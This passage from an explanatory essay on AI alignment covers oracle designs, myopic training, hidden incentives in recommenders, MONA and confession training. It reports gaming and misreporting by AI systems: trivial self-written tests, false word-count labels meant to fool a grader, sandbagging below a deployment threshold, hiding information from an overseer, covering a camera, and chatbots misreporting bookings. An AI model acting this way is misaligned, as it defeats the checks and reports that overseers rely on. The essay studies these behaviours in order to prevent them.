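Armstrong and two colleagues had considered a related idea in 2012, making an oracle indifferent to whether anyone reads its answer. One way to do this is to pay the same expected reward in both cases. Let $V(o)$ be the average score of answer $o$ when nobody reads it. Paying $V(o)$ for read answers too makes the total

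$$\varepsilon V(o)+(1-\varepsilon)V(o)=V(o)$$

Indifference favours the same answer as the later counterfactual oracle design, but that design can give the oracle a reason to tamper with the random draw. The oracle scores zero when its answer is read, so it does better with the answer erased if erased answers usually score above zero. If the score is a loss, and so never above zero, it does better with the answer read. Indifference removes the reason to tamper, but the developer then has to estimate what an answer would have scored in a world that didn't happen.

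### A form of supervised learning

*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Wei Dai, 2019) describes the proposal as ordinary machine learning. A simple program compares the oracle's output with a label, the correct answer recorded for training, and the output doesn't influence that label. The oracle keeps learning while people use it, but only from a random selection of questions.

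The random draw distinguishes this method from training on old data. Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* describes the usual routine, in which a developer collects labelled examples, trains a system and then deploys it. Those examples become less relevant as the world changes. If any new question might be drawn for training, the training questions resemble the ones people actually use the system for. And if the system can't tell which questions will be drawn, it can't behave well only on those.

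Learning this way is slow. If the developer erases 1% of answers, a question asked every day provides about four training examples a year. Some questions also require someone to act without the oracle's advice. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that to train the oracle on whether a medical treatment works, someone has to test the treatment after an erasure. For the sleep supplement, that would mean running a trial when nobody has seen the oracle's answer.

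Dai thought it misleading to call the design safe without qualification. He listed several remaining problems:

- The oracle might predict that a hostile government or AI will later control its training signal, and give answers that suit the future controller.
- It might conclude that it is probably in a simulation, and answer to please whoever runs the simulation.
- If it can't predict something exactly, its approximation could be dangerous. An oracle that imitates a person imperfectly might imitate someone with different values.
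- Training might produce a system that pursues something other than accuracy on the current question.

The first two require an oracle that reasons about unusual futures and cares about them, and there is little evidence about how likely training is to produce one. The last is a more general difficulty, and Alex Turner's objection in the discussion shows how it arises here. The program that computes the reward runs in the same physical world as the oracle. He argued that even if the developer makes this program hard to hack, the oracle will still be looking for ways to hack it.

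Dai first replied that a simple comparison with an independent label should at least be much harder to attack than a human grader. That seems right, but it doesn't fully answer Turner, and Dai changed his mind as the discussion went on. A system that tries to match the true label behaves identically to one that tries to make the computed error small, as long as neither can hack the program. Training therefore can't select one over the other. Even the system that tries to match the label might try to do so by changing the label. The developer needs a system that acts as if it had no influence on the label, even if it discovers that it does. Dai called this a rather unnatural kind of agent.

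These objections concern the trained system's aims and don't refute the arithmetic. Erasure removes the training reward for influencing the bank, but it can't guarantee that training never produces a system with other aims.

The design also assumes that the oracle optimizes only for the current episode, which here is a single question. Training is *myopic* if it doesn't credit an answer with rewards that arrive later. A commenter in Dai's discussion gave an example of training that looks myopic but isn't. A program replaces the system's parameters with random ones after every failure and leaves them alone after every success. Given enough time, this process will settle on a system that succeeds on every later question, perhaps because its answers make those questions easier. Ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts parameters to reduce the error on the current example, has no obvious mechanism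 like this. But another commenter thought it might still produce a system that optimizes for later episodes, if such systems are simpler or easier for training to find.

### When one hidden answer isn't enough

After an erasure, people still want to know whether the bank will fail, so they are likely to ask again. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking again because, if the oracle expects people to read the second answer, its hidden first answer must predict a world that the second answer has influenced.

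In the discussion of Armstrong's *Oracle paper*, a reader suggested having the oracle assume that all its future answers will stay hidden too. Armstrong replied that this makes its answers depend on a very improbable world. If each answer has a 1% chance of being hidden, the chance of three in a row is one in a million, and by then the person asking would probably behave strangely out of frustration. He preferred to hide answers less often and forbid repeated questions, although hiding fewer answers also slows learning.

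Using several oracles causes the same problem even if everyone asks only once. Rubi and Johannes imagine two companies, each with a counterfactual oracle that predicts prices. Each company hides its own oracle's answer during training, but the public can still read the other oracle's answer.

Suppose two newspapers do this with the bank, and customers react to one published forecast as they did in the original example. If one oracle forecasts 10%, the bank fails 18% of the time, so the other learns to forecast 18%. The first then moves to 24.4%, and the two continue toward 50%. Neither oracle is rewarded for influencing the bank, but together they recreate the self-fulfilling forecast that erasure was supposed to prevent. The newspapers could use a shared random draw to hide both answers at the same time, but every influential oracle would have to take part.

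A counterfactual oracle's bad answers can also do harm by accident. Erasure removes the incentive to write a manipulative message, but it doesn't filter the messages people read. An untrained system might produce a harmful message by chance, though the probability of it producing something as specific as an effective plea for release is presumably tiny.

### A short list of possible answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke also proposed a *low-bandwidth oracle*, which can only choose from a list of answers that people have judged safe in advance. In the extreme case, the list contains just "yes" and "no". The oracle can't compose its own answers, so it can't write a persuasive plea for release. People read every answer and act on it before the oracle gets its reward.

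This allows questions that a counterfactual oracle can't handle well. For example, a funder looking for a promising research project could fund both the oracle's pick and a randomly chosen project, then reward the oracle according to how much better its pick turned out. The funder can judge this afterward without having defined success precisely.

But a short answer can still change events. If the oracle must choose between "the bank will survive" and "the bank will fail", and customers react as they would to forecasts of 0% and 100%, each answer comes true 90% of the time. An oracle rewarded only for being right has no reason to prefer the answer that saves the bank. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions for which the best answer stays the same whether or not the oracle gives it. The worst questions are ones where naming an unlikely possibility makes it likely. Following this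 recommendation requires people to know something about the oracle's influence before they ask.

The list also limits how much the oracle can tell people. Suppose they are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, which allows 32 answers, but they want to choose among 1,024 projects, which takes 10 bits. They could ask two oracles for half the answer each. If they can't check one half before getting the other, the oracles could combine two harmless pieces into a harmful message and both benefit from its effect. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose settling each oracle's reward before asking the next question, which works only if people can check the parts separately.

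### Answering without modelling the effects

Erasure and short lists are ways to control an oracle that would otherwise consider the effects of its answers. A more ambitious aim is to build an oracle that never considers those effects, which Rubi and Johannes call *consequence-blind*. It treats the rest of the world as fixed while it chooses a prediction, so it has no reason to choose one fixed point over another.

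Byrnes, who analysed the reward button, has described one version. The oracle searches its model of the world for a fixed number of steps and outputs its best guess, without working out what will happen when someone reads it. He argued that it could never deceive or manipulate anyone, because both require modelling the effects of what one says. He only speculated about how to build such an oracle, and considered this an open problem.

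His argument holds for planned deception, but not for deception in the broader sense used earlier, which requires no planning. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated thumbs-ups may have purely out of habit told users that failed bookings had succeeded. If a developer builds an oracle that can't consider the effects of its answers and then trains it on user satisfaction, the training will select answers by their effects, so the reward must not depend on those effects either.

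An oracle that ignores its influence has no incentive to cause harm, but it also can't foresee the harm its answers might cause. It can't warn the newspaper that publishing the forecast might start a bank run, so someone else has to decide which answers are safe to publish.

It is also hard to tell whether a system is blind in the right way. Rubi and Johannes concluded that blindness to every kind of influence would be ideal for safety but is unlikely to arise by default, and that nobody knew how to make it more likely through training. A developer could try to remove the system's knowledge that it exists, but this could make its predictions less accurate, and the system might again infer that it exists from a fact as simple as that machines can make predictions.

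In 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a larger design of this type called *Scientist AI*, which is meant to explain the world rather than act in it or please people. One part generates theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions. Both parts keep track of uncertainty, so when several theories fit the data, the answer should reflect all of them instead of the most convenient one.

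In the bank example, a user could ask such a system how likely the bank is to fail if nobody publishes a forecast, and how likely it is to fail if the newspaper publishes a forecast of 10%. A correct system would answer 10% and 18%. Because each question specifies what is published, the system gains nothing by steering toward a particular outcome, and the newspaper can see the effect of publishing before it decides. The counterfactual oracle gives only the first number.

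But most hypothetical questions have no training examples, so the second number depends on how well the system's theories describe customers who read forecasts. Exact reasoning over all plausible theories would also take far too much computation, so a real system would have to approximate it with a trained network. The developer would then need evidence that the network hadn't learned to favour answers for their effects. People could also rebuild an agent around an honest predictor by repeatedly asking it which action would achieve a goal and carrying out the answer. The combined system would pursue that goal even if the predictor still didn't choose its answers for their effects.

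## Steering users toward easier questions

An ordinary answer can change what the user asks next, just as a published forecast can change the event it predicts. When training adds up rewards over several questions, an AI can raise its total by giving a slightly worse answer that leads to an easier question, because answers to easy questions usually earn more reward than answers to hard ones.

Suppose a user who takes blood-pressure tablets asks about the sleep supplement. An honest answer explains that the evidence is weak and that supplements can interact with other medicines. It scores 0.9, but the user then asks whether this supplement is safe with their tablets, a hard question on which the AI scores only 0.6. A slanted answer skips the other medicines and dwells on doses. It scores 0.8, and the user then asks how many milligrams two capsules contain, on which the AI scores 0.98. If $\gamma$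 is the weight of the later reward relative to the present one, the totals are

$$\text{honest: } 0.9+0.6\gamma\qquad\qquad\text{slanted: } 0.8+0.98\gamma$$

With equal weights, the slanted answer earns a total reward of 1.78, against 1.5 for the alternative. It earns more whenever $0.38\gamma>0.1$, which means the later reward has more than about 26% of the weight of the present one. If the system starts out giving the slanted answer 10% of the time and the drift penalty $\beta$ is 0.1, the best policy gives it about 65% of the time when training weights both rewards equally, and about 4% of the time when training counts only the first.

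The figures are invented, but both kinds of reward allow this pattern. An accuracy reward is higher on average for the milligram question because the AI almost always gets it right. A satisfaction reward may also be higher, because a quick, definite answer pleases people more than "ask your pharmacist". Even the reward for honest confidence averages 0.98 on a question the AI is 99% sure of and about 0.6 on one it is 77% sure of, so the AI still gets more reward if the user asks easier questions.

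An AI could influence what a user asks next in several ways. It could discourage a hard topic by saying something like "Researchers will never agree about interactions, so I wouldn't worry", much as the booking assistant talked users out of booking. It could end each answer by suggesting a follow-up it handles well, such as writing a bedtime routine. Over many conversations, it could narrow a user's interests, so that someone who used to ask why treatments work asks only about doses. It could also make users more reliant on it, so that they bring it sums they used to do themselves and stop checking the results.

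Reliance also increases the AI's total reward because a sum of rewards grows with the number of questions. If a complete answer scores 0.9 and the user leaves satisfied, the AI gets 0.9. If it leaves something out, scores 0.8, and scores another 0.8 when the user comes back for the missing part, it gets 1.6. A developer can remove this advantage by averaging the rewards instead of adding them. But averaging doesn't help with the blood-pressure example, where the slanted conversation averages 0.89 and the honest one averages 0.75.

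Influencing the user's next question can be legitimate. Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use cause-and-effect diagrams to distinguish two reasons an AI might have for influencing something: to get information, or to control its reward. Asking "Do you take any other medicines?" changes the user's next message, but it raises the reward only by giving the AI information for its next answer. Steering the user toward the milligram question raises the reward even if the AI learns nothing from the user's reply. The two can look alike, since a clarifying question can also move the conversation to a familiar topic.

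### A test for hidden incentives

Whether an AI learns to steer users depends on the training method as well as the reward. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied algorithms that change the data they will later receive. Their main example is a system that recommends articles and is scored on how well it predicts what users will click. It can improve its score by learning to predict better or by changing its users so that their clicks become easier to predict. The researchers call the incentive to change users *hidden* if the learning algorithm behaves as if it weren't there.

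They built two small tests in which a learner can do better later by doing worse now. In the first, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round. That prediction adds at least 0.25 of squared error now but removes the error on the other number later, just as giving the slanted answer loses 0.1 but leads to an easier question.

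In the second test, the learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| Move now | After cooperating last round | After defecting last round |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0 | −1 |
| Defect | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Defecting always raises the learner's reward by half a point in the current round and lowers its reward by a full point in the next. A learner that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set $\gamma$ to 0, so the learner should ignore the next round and defect. Cooperation counts as failure here because the learner is giving up present reward to improve its future situation.

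Learners without an outer selection step almost never failed. In *population-based training*, many learners train side by side and a program regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations trained this way often failed both tests, especially when replacements were frequent, even though each learner optimised only for the current round.

Krueger and colleagues found two likely causes. One is that the outer program selects over a longer period than the learners do, so it keeps learners that gave up reward earlier and gained more later. When the researchers replaced it with an outer program that added up rewards over several rounds, learners again began to cooperate, but they didn't when it used only a single round.

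The other cause is a correlation between a learner's habits and its situation. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last round too, so it tends to be in the better column of the table. In one example, five learners all cooperate until one switches to defecting. The defector scores 0.5, and the program copies it over another learner. In the next round, the copy scores 0.5 because the learner it replaced had cooperated, while the original defector scores −0.5 because it had defected. The program then overwrites the original with the copy. Defectors keep replacing each other in this way, and the cooperators survive.

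This second cause doesn't require a population. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each move, mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, even with $\gamma$ at 0. This failure occurred only when the researchers gave it one artificial memory and fixed its first situation. Otherwise, it always learned to defect.

A company that trains its chatbot on one answer at a time could create an outer loop without planning to. Meta, for example, compared versions of its AI characters in week-long tests of engagement. If one version happened to lead people toward things it did well, they might come back more often. The test would then favour that version, even though training had never rewarded an answer for its effect on later questions. But choosing between a few versions is far weaker selection than repeatedly replacing a fifth of a large population, so we can't tell from the experiments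 how big this effect would be.

### The recommender experiment

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, one user arrives, a small neural network trained only to predict clicks picks an article for the top position, and the user clicks on something. Users of that type then become more interested in the topic they were shown, and more or less likely to return depending on how much the article interested them.

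Population-based training made the network learn faster and become more accurate. It also changed the users' interests and the mix of users faster, and it changed the interests more overall. After a few hundred steps, the site typically had only one type of user left. Among networks with the same accuracy, those from population-based training had caused more change if their accuracy was above 60% and less if it was below.

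The researchers stress that they built the simulation so that recommendations would change users. They tested whether the training method made the change larger. It did, as long as the user types started out about equally common and the mix of users shifted faster than their interests.

Krueger and colleagues propose *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that when one learner gives up reward now, another gets the later benefit. In the two small tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour nearly to its level under ordinary training, although learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time in small populations with very frequent replacement. It failed in the news simulation, where it made no clear difference to how much users changed under population-based training and mainly slowed learning without it. Krueger and colleagues think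 that as the copies of the site drift apart, each needs different recommendations, so a network moving between them can't learn any of them well.

Another difficulty with swapping chatbot users is that they may all talk to copies of the same model. Moving users between copies changes little, because each copy receives users whom an identical model has already steered.

### Have recommenders made people more predictable?

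In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell went much further. He claimed that social media algorithms designed to maximise clicks through the content they select learn to make users more predictable by changing their preferences. Because users with extreme political views tend to click more predictably, he counted the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

The incentive he describes is real for some kinds of training. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), which Russell co-wrote, argues that recommenders trained to optimise over a long horizon have a direct incentive to shift users' preferences. But a system trained only to win the next click gets no reward for making the user more predictable next month. Training would favour that effect, rather than produce it by accident, only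 with a longer horizon or some outer selection. Facebook has experimented with reinforcement learning to decide which notifications to send, so longer horizons aren't purely hypothetical, but that doesn't show whether the training led the system to change what people want.

A recommender might not learn to change its users' preferences, because doing so is hard and the effect on later clicks is noisy. It can probably gain more by predicting existing preferences better. The experiments by Carroll and colleagues and by Krueger and colleagues used simulated users, so they don't settle how strong the effect is in a real feed.

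Amazon book ratings provide some evidence from a real service. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (Rystrøm, 2023) analysed ratings from 1998 to 2018 using Barrier-to-Exit, a measure that estimates how hard it is for a user to change preferences. The barrier rose over time, and the rise was highly statistically significant. This is what one would expect if recommendations had made it increasingly hard for people to change their preferences. But the study looked only at users who had changed their preferences by this measure, and Amazon's catalogue and customers changed along with its algorithms over those twenty years, so the data can't separate these causes. Difficulty moving from one kind of book to another is also very different from political extremism.

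Krueger and colleagues discuss an earlier study of 50,000 American internet users that complicates the political part of the claim. Use of social media and search engines was associated with more exposure to opposing views, but also with greater ideological distance between users. The news simulation also suggests that a site's audience can become more predictable without anyone's preferences changing, because the unpredictable users leave. Krueger and colleagues say only that hidden incentives can play a role in filter bubbles and fake news, and don't claim that these incentives are mostly responsible.

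Russell was right that the incentive can exist, and the Amazon data fit a mild version of his claim. But none of these studies comes close to showing that algorithms learned to radicalise people because doing so made them easier to predict.

Among the experiments with simulated users, the one with the booking assistant provides the closest evidence on whether chatbots steer users toward easier questions. The runs with longer conversations don't show whether this happens, because the researchers were looking for harmful replies rather than easier questions. A company could test for steering fairly directly by randomly assigning users to a model trained on single answers or one trained on whole conversations, then having raters who don't know which model each user had judge how hard the users' next questions are.

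### One question at a time

The simplest remedy is to treat each question as a separate episode, which much chatbot training already does. Training then favours the honest answer because it scores 0.9 and the alternative scores 0.8.

This only helps if the reward for an answer excludes what comes later. A reward based on Meta's predictions of whether the user will continue the conversation would factor the user's next message into the score for the current answer, even in an episode with a single answer. The same happens if a grader reads the whole conversation before scoring the first reply.

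Treating each question as a separate training episode also means the AI gets no credit for groundwork that improves later answers. For example, asking "Do you take any other medicines?" may answer little by itself but help the AI give a much better answer next. The AI has a reason to ask it only if the grader values the question itself.

A developer might compromise by discounting later rewards heavily. In the blood-pressure example, any weight below 26% is enough. But if the slanted answer makes every later question easier, and not just the next one, its advantage becomes

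$$-0.1+0.38\,(\gamma+\gamma^2+\gamma^3+\dots)=-0.1+0.38\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

which is positive once $\gamma$ exceeds about 21%. The cost of slanting matters more. If a subtler slant lowers the present score by only 0.01, it pays to steer the user toward a single easier question at any weight above about 2.6%. Discounting therefore sets a price on steering, and any weight above zero leaves some cheap steering worthwhile.

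Discounting also shrinks later penalties, so the developer loses much of the benefit of delaying ratings. It might be better to correct an answer's score when later facts show the answer was wrong, without counting the scores on later questions.

Some people worry that separate instances of an AI could coordinate even with a weight of zero. Suppose a fresh copy of the same model answers each question and cares only about its own reward. A copy that slants its answer loses 0.1 and gains nothing, because another copy gets the easier question. But it might reason that all copies think alike, so if it slants, the copy before it probably did too. If slanting always lowers the score by 0.1 and every copy slants, each gets an easy question and scores 0.88. If every copy is honest, each gets a hard question and scores 0.6. This is the prisoner's dilemma from the second test, except that the AI now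 cooperates because it reasons that the other copies will do the same.

Ordinary training gives a model little reason to reason like this. When the question is easy, an honest answer scores 0.98 and a slanted one 0.88. If training compares several answers to the same question, they all benefit equally from its being easy, so the honest one wins. Q-learning was vulnerable in the prisoner's dilemma partly because it had no information about which situation it was in, so it gave its moves credit for situations that its habits had produced. A chatbot receives the question as input, so the argument about coordination applies mostly to an AI that has acquired other aims and reasons about its copies. A memory that carries notes from one conversation to the next would make coordination easier for such an AI, since its copies could leave each other messages.

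### Approval in place of later rewards

People also want an AI to do work now that helps with later answers, which single-question training doesn't reward. In 2014, Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the guarded vault example, suggested a way to address this. An *approval-directed agent* estimates how highly an overseer would rate each possible action if the overseer thought about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. The overseer considers an action's possible consequences when rating it, but the agent isn't rewarded for what actually happens.

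In the blood-pressure example, the overseer would ask whether leaving out the other medicines serves the user. If the slanted answer leads the user to ask an easier question, that counts in the answer's favour only if the overseer wants it to. Christiano argued that such an agent acts only in ways that look good to both it and the overseer. This is also its main drawback, since an agent playing chess, for example, would make the moves the overseer thinks are good and miss those that are better than the overseer realises. The overseer's mistakes also remain a problem, because a thorough enough search will find an answer that the overseer rates too highly.

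Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned a similar idea into a training method and tested it. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. At each step, training favours the action $a$ in situation $s$ with the highest

$$r^{I}(s,a)+r^{A}(s,a)$$

where $r^{I}$ is the immediate reward and $r^{A}$ is the overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. Rewards from later steps don't enter the sum.

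If the overseer gives the honest answer 0.2 for preparing the user to ask about their tablets and gives the slanted one nothing, the honest answer wins by 1.1 to 0.8. But if the overseer mistakes the slant for a helpful change of subject and gives it 0.4, the slanted answer wins by 1.2 to 1.1. The slanted answer also wins if the overseer simply predicts future reward. The correct predictions would be 0.98 after the slanted answer and 0.6 after the honest one, which would again bring the totals to 1.78 and 1.5. Farquhar and colleagues describe a similar danger if the overseer relies on a prediction market, because traders might notice that a trick will earn reward and bid up its price without anyone explaining why.

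Their first experiment comes closest to steering, because the AI writes the tests used to grade it. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, was given a programming problem described in plain words. It first wrote tests for the solution, which another language model scored on whether they were valid and correct. It then wrote a program and earned reward if the program passed those tests. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the program's reward also reinforced the way the model had written the tests. The model learned to write correct but trivial tests, then programs that passed them without solving the problem. David Lindner, one of the researchers, gave Filan (2025) an example in which the only test checks that an empty list gives zero, and the program always returns zero.

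MONA used the same scores but didn't pass the program's reward back to the tests. Over ten runs of each method, the models trained with MONA earned less of the reward the researchers had specified but wrote programs that did better on separate, high-quality tests. They occasionally tried the trick during training, but MONA didn't reinforce it.

Filan wondered why the trick of writing trivial tests didn't survive, since a grader scoring only correctness should rate a correct trivial test as highly as a thorough one. Lindner replied that the language model doing the grading probably also gave credit for thoroughness, though its instructions mentioned only correctness. He thought this made it a fair stand-in for a person who finds trivial tests odd. The team hadn't tried rewarding correctness alone. I think Filan's point limits the result. Removing the credit for later rewards stops training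 from pushing toward easy tests, but pushing away from them takes some disapproval, however slight.

Overseers may be less likely to disapprove when this happens in a conversation. Lindner expects the first steps of a long-term trick to look strange to people, who will then rate them lower even if they can't say what is wrong. An exam with one trivial question does look strange, but "Would you like me to write you a bedtime routine?" looks like good service. An overseer would have to notice that such offers keep replacing the user's harder questions.

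In a second experiment, on loan applications, ordinary training taught a model to hide forbidden information in a summary so that it could use it later. MONA prevented this only when the overseer's approval didn't depend on observed results. A chatbot developer would therefore have to collect the overseer's judgement before the user replies. This conflicts with hindsight ratings, which deliberately take results into account. Farquhar and colleagues think that judging in advance, combined with other ways of helping the overseer, will be safer with AI much more capable than people.

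The third experiment varied how far ahead the AI optimised. The AI was meant to push one block into a hole on a small grid, and a camera ended the episode when it saw a block go in. The AI gained 1 point for each block and lost 0.01 for each step. When it looked far enough ahead, it used one block to cover the camera and then pushed both into the hole. With a horizon of one step and good approval, it pushed in only one block, as intended. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the AI needed a longer horizon to complete the task. Even with large errors, they could find a horizon that let the AI complete the task but was too short for it to learn to cover the camera.

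MONA somewhat reduces performance, because the AI won't learn a good strategy if the overseer can't see its value. The researchers' example is a move the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players thought it was a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. Because of this loss in performance, and because people could still catch and correct most such tricks, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025.

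It also does not deal with deception inside a single answer. The AI still gains by misleading the overseer about where an answer will lead, and flattery still raises the immediate score as well as before. Filan put a related objection to Lindner, which the researcher Richard Ngo had raised in 2020. An overseer who judges an action by imagining its future can imagine that future wrongly. In Filan's version, an AI is writing a book, and the overseer approves the first paragraph after picturing a finished book that will sell well, without realising that this book is propaganda for AI. Training would then reward the first step of a long plan even though no later reward reached that step.

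## A separate reward for admitting faults in an answer

An overseer who approves a slanted answer could correct the mistake if the AI pointed out the slant, but ordinary training discourages the AI from doing so. If an answer about the sleep supplement cites three trials and ends with "I didn't open two of these", a grader will probably score it lower than the same answer without that sentence. A reward for stated confidence doesn't help much, because stated confidence is about how likely the answer is to be right, not how the AI produced it.

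OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) proposes rewarding a model separately for admitting faults in its answer. After answering, the model writes a report, called a *confession*, on whether it followed its instructions and where it cut corners. A grader scores the confession only for honesty, and nothing in it affects the reward for the answer.

The problem hasn't gone away. OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, partly because the model wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

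### How the training works

OpenAI tried the method on a version of GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model. The training has four steps:

1. The model answers a request, and a grader scores the answer as usual for correctness, helpfulness, style, safety and so on.
2. After some answers, a system message asks for a confession. The model lists everything the answer should have done, including what the user only implied. It then assesses whether the answer did each of these things, and notes any doubts or difficult judgement calls.
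3. A separate reward model reads the request, the answer and the confession. It scores the confession for completeness and accuracy.
4. Training applies this score only to the confession.

The reward model in step 3 scores the confession on whether it gives a complete account and supports it with evidence. It has no answer key showing whether the original answer was faulty. If OpenAI had such a key, it could penalise the fault directly.

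In one example, a user asked for a letter from a famous chef trying a new sport, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. In its private reasoning, the model wrote that exact counts were hard to ensure and that it should approximate. It then put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence regardless of the actual count, which could fool a grader that is bad at counting. In its confession, the model wrote that it had described the sport as asked but had failed to meet the word counts.

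OpenAI presents this as an admission of cheating. But in OpenAI's paraphrase, the confession mentions the labels and describes what happened as a failed attempt. It admits the fault without stating that the false labels could mislead a grader.

### Why an admission should be cheap

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the method to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in, collect a reward for doing so, and still keep the reward it got by cheating.

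The argument for a separate reward is that lying in a confession earns less than lying in an answer, even if the second grader isn't hard to fool. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming problem and a 50% chance of tricking the grader with a fake solution. Trying to trick the grader then earns more reward on average. But when the model is asked about its answer afterwards, it can show how the trick worked without having to solve the problem. The grader can check that specific claim much more easily than it can search a whole program for faults.

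Let $a$ be the chance that the grader accepts a true admission and $d$ the chance that it accepts a false denial. If an accepted confession earns 1 point and a rejected one earns 0, and if admitting the fault also costs the model $\ell$ points of the answer's reward, then admitting it pays when

$$a-\ell>d$$

The separate reward is meant to make $\ell$ zero. In that case, if the grader accepts 95% of true admissions and 50% of false denials, admitting a fault earns 0.95 points on average and denying it earns 0.5. Admitting it would still earn more if doing so lowered the reward by 0.4 points, but not if it lowered the reward by 0.5.

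OpenAI tested this by using the same weak grader for both rewards in the word-count task. As training went on, the model learned to fool the grader with false labels, so the grader became worse at spotting faulty answers. The confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly 100% of its failures. This is good evidence that a weak grader can train honest confessions when the fault is obvious once someone points it out. It also shows that honest confessions don't stop the answers from getting worse.

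### How often the model confessed

OpenAI tested the trained model on tasks different from those in its training, designed to provoke bad behaviour such as inventing facts, breaking instructions, cheating and scheming. On average, the model both broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases.

That is a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well. If the model misbehaved in 40% of cases, it concealed or missed about one fault in nine, but if it misbehaved in only 10%, it concealed or missed nearly half. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of the research, reports that the model confessed to at least half of its misbehaviour in 11 of 12 evaluations.

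The same summary gives a breakdown for five tests of hallucination:

| | Confessed | Didn't confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Didn't hallucinate | 11% | 42.2% |

By these figures, the model did not confess to about 7% of its hallucinations. But the four shares add up to only 95.3%, and if the missing cases were all unconfessed hallucinations, the figure would be about 16%.

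The false confessions may be the bigger practical problem. The model confessed to a hallucination in about a fifth of the cases where there was none. If it did the same in ordinary use, where perhaps 20 answers in 1,000 contain a hallucination, it would confess to about 19 real hallucinations and 200 imaginary ones. Readers would soon stop taking the confessions seriously. The false-confession rate might well be lower on ordinary questions, since these tests were meant to be difficult.

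Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer, somewhat improved round of training. When the model had done nothing wrong, training made little difference, because its confessions were usually correct even before training. When it had misbehaved, training made it much more likely to state that it had broken a particular instruction, and less likely to write only that it was unsure.

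The exception was a test of *sandbagging*, which means deliberately doing badly. The model had learned that developers wouldn't deploy it if it scored above 50%. After training, it seemed to confess less fully. When the researchers read these confessions, they found that most of the apparent failures were borderline, because the model admitted submitting wrong answers but not that it had done so to stay under the limit. As in the chef's letter, it reported what it had done more readily than why. That may be enough for a user, but a developer who wants to know whether a model is scheming needs to know its reasons.

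It is less clear whether the training changed the main answers. OpenAI also trained a control model the same way but without confessions, but its announcement doesn't include a comparison of the two models' answers. The method gives little reason to expect better answers, and OpenAI describes confessions as a way to reveal bad behaviour, not to prevent it.

### When the grader can't detect the fault

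Suppose the AI describes a supplement trial mainly through its happiest participants, and the grader hasn't read the trial. A confession that calls the summary fair would nearly always pass, say 99% of the time. A true admission might pass only 95% of the time, because the grader could misunderstand it or think it too scrupulous. With $d$ at 0.99 and $a$ at 0.95, the AI earns more reward on average by denying the fault, even though admitting it wouldn't lower the answer's reward.

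A commenter on Barak and colleagues' post objected that a model could write its confessions by imitating its grader, as the reporter described earlier does. It might report that all is well, or offer a mostly harmless fault as the worst thing it did. Checking such a confession is as hard as checking the original answer, so it loses the advantage it had in the programming example. Another commenter dismissed the approach as a rediscovery of the problem Christiano and colleagues had started from four years earlier.

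The first commenter did expect confessions to help while AIs are bad at predicting which false statements will go undetected. As with the satisfaction button, a model benefits from lying selectively only if it can tell where it would be caught. A developer can therefore reduce the benefit somewhat by varying how it checks confessions, as a third commenter suggested, but a more capable model will probably be better at guessing which checks it faces.

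Training might also produce a general habit of honest reporting that extends to faults no grader can see. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which Li and colleagues trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions. The models then also admitted to hidden aims in tests designed to draw these out. A commenter on the confessions post argued that a language model may already have an honest "persona" that training only needs to strengthen, and that occasional grading errors wouldn't undo this. The reply was that models tolerate random errors but learn from systematic ones. Undetectable faults lead to systematic errors because the grader always rewards denying them.

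### When the model doesn't know that it erred

OpenAI reports that almost all the missed faults came from real confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. If this is right, few of them were deliberate lies. But a confession can still mislead the user. If the model learned a wrong figure about the supplement and never doubted it, it may confess that its answer was accurate.

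Sycophancy may be a particularly hard case, since a model can flatter out of habit. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tested whether models could predict their own behaviour from an abstract description of a situation. Their direct predictions barely correlated with what they did (0.04 on average), and they almost always denied that they would be sycophantic. Among the methods that relied only on a description, the best was to ask which of two situations was more likely to produce the behaviour, but its correlation was only 0.22. The models also understated their harmful behaviour, though much less when asked about AI assistants in general.

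A confession is easier than a prediction because the model can read the answer it is reporting on. Barak and colleagues add that the model has access to the internal calculations behind the answer, which a separate program reading the answer would lack. They don't yet know how much this helps. One way to find out would be to compare a model's confessions about its own answers with its reports on another model's answers.

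A confession also covers only what the model is asked about. A model asked about instructions and uncertainties can answer honestly without mentioning a kind of fault that nobody thought to ask about.

### When one reward leaks into the other

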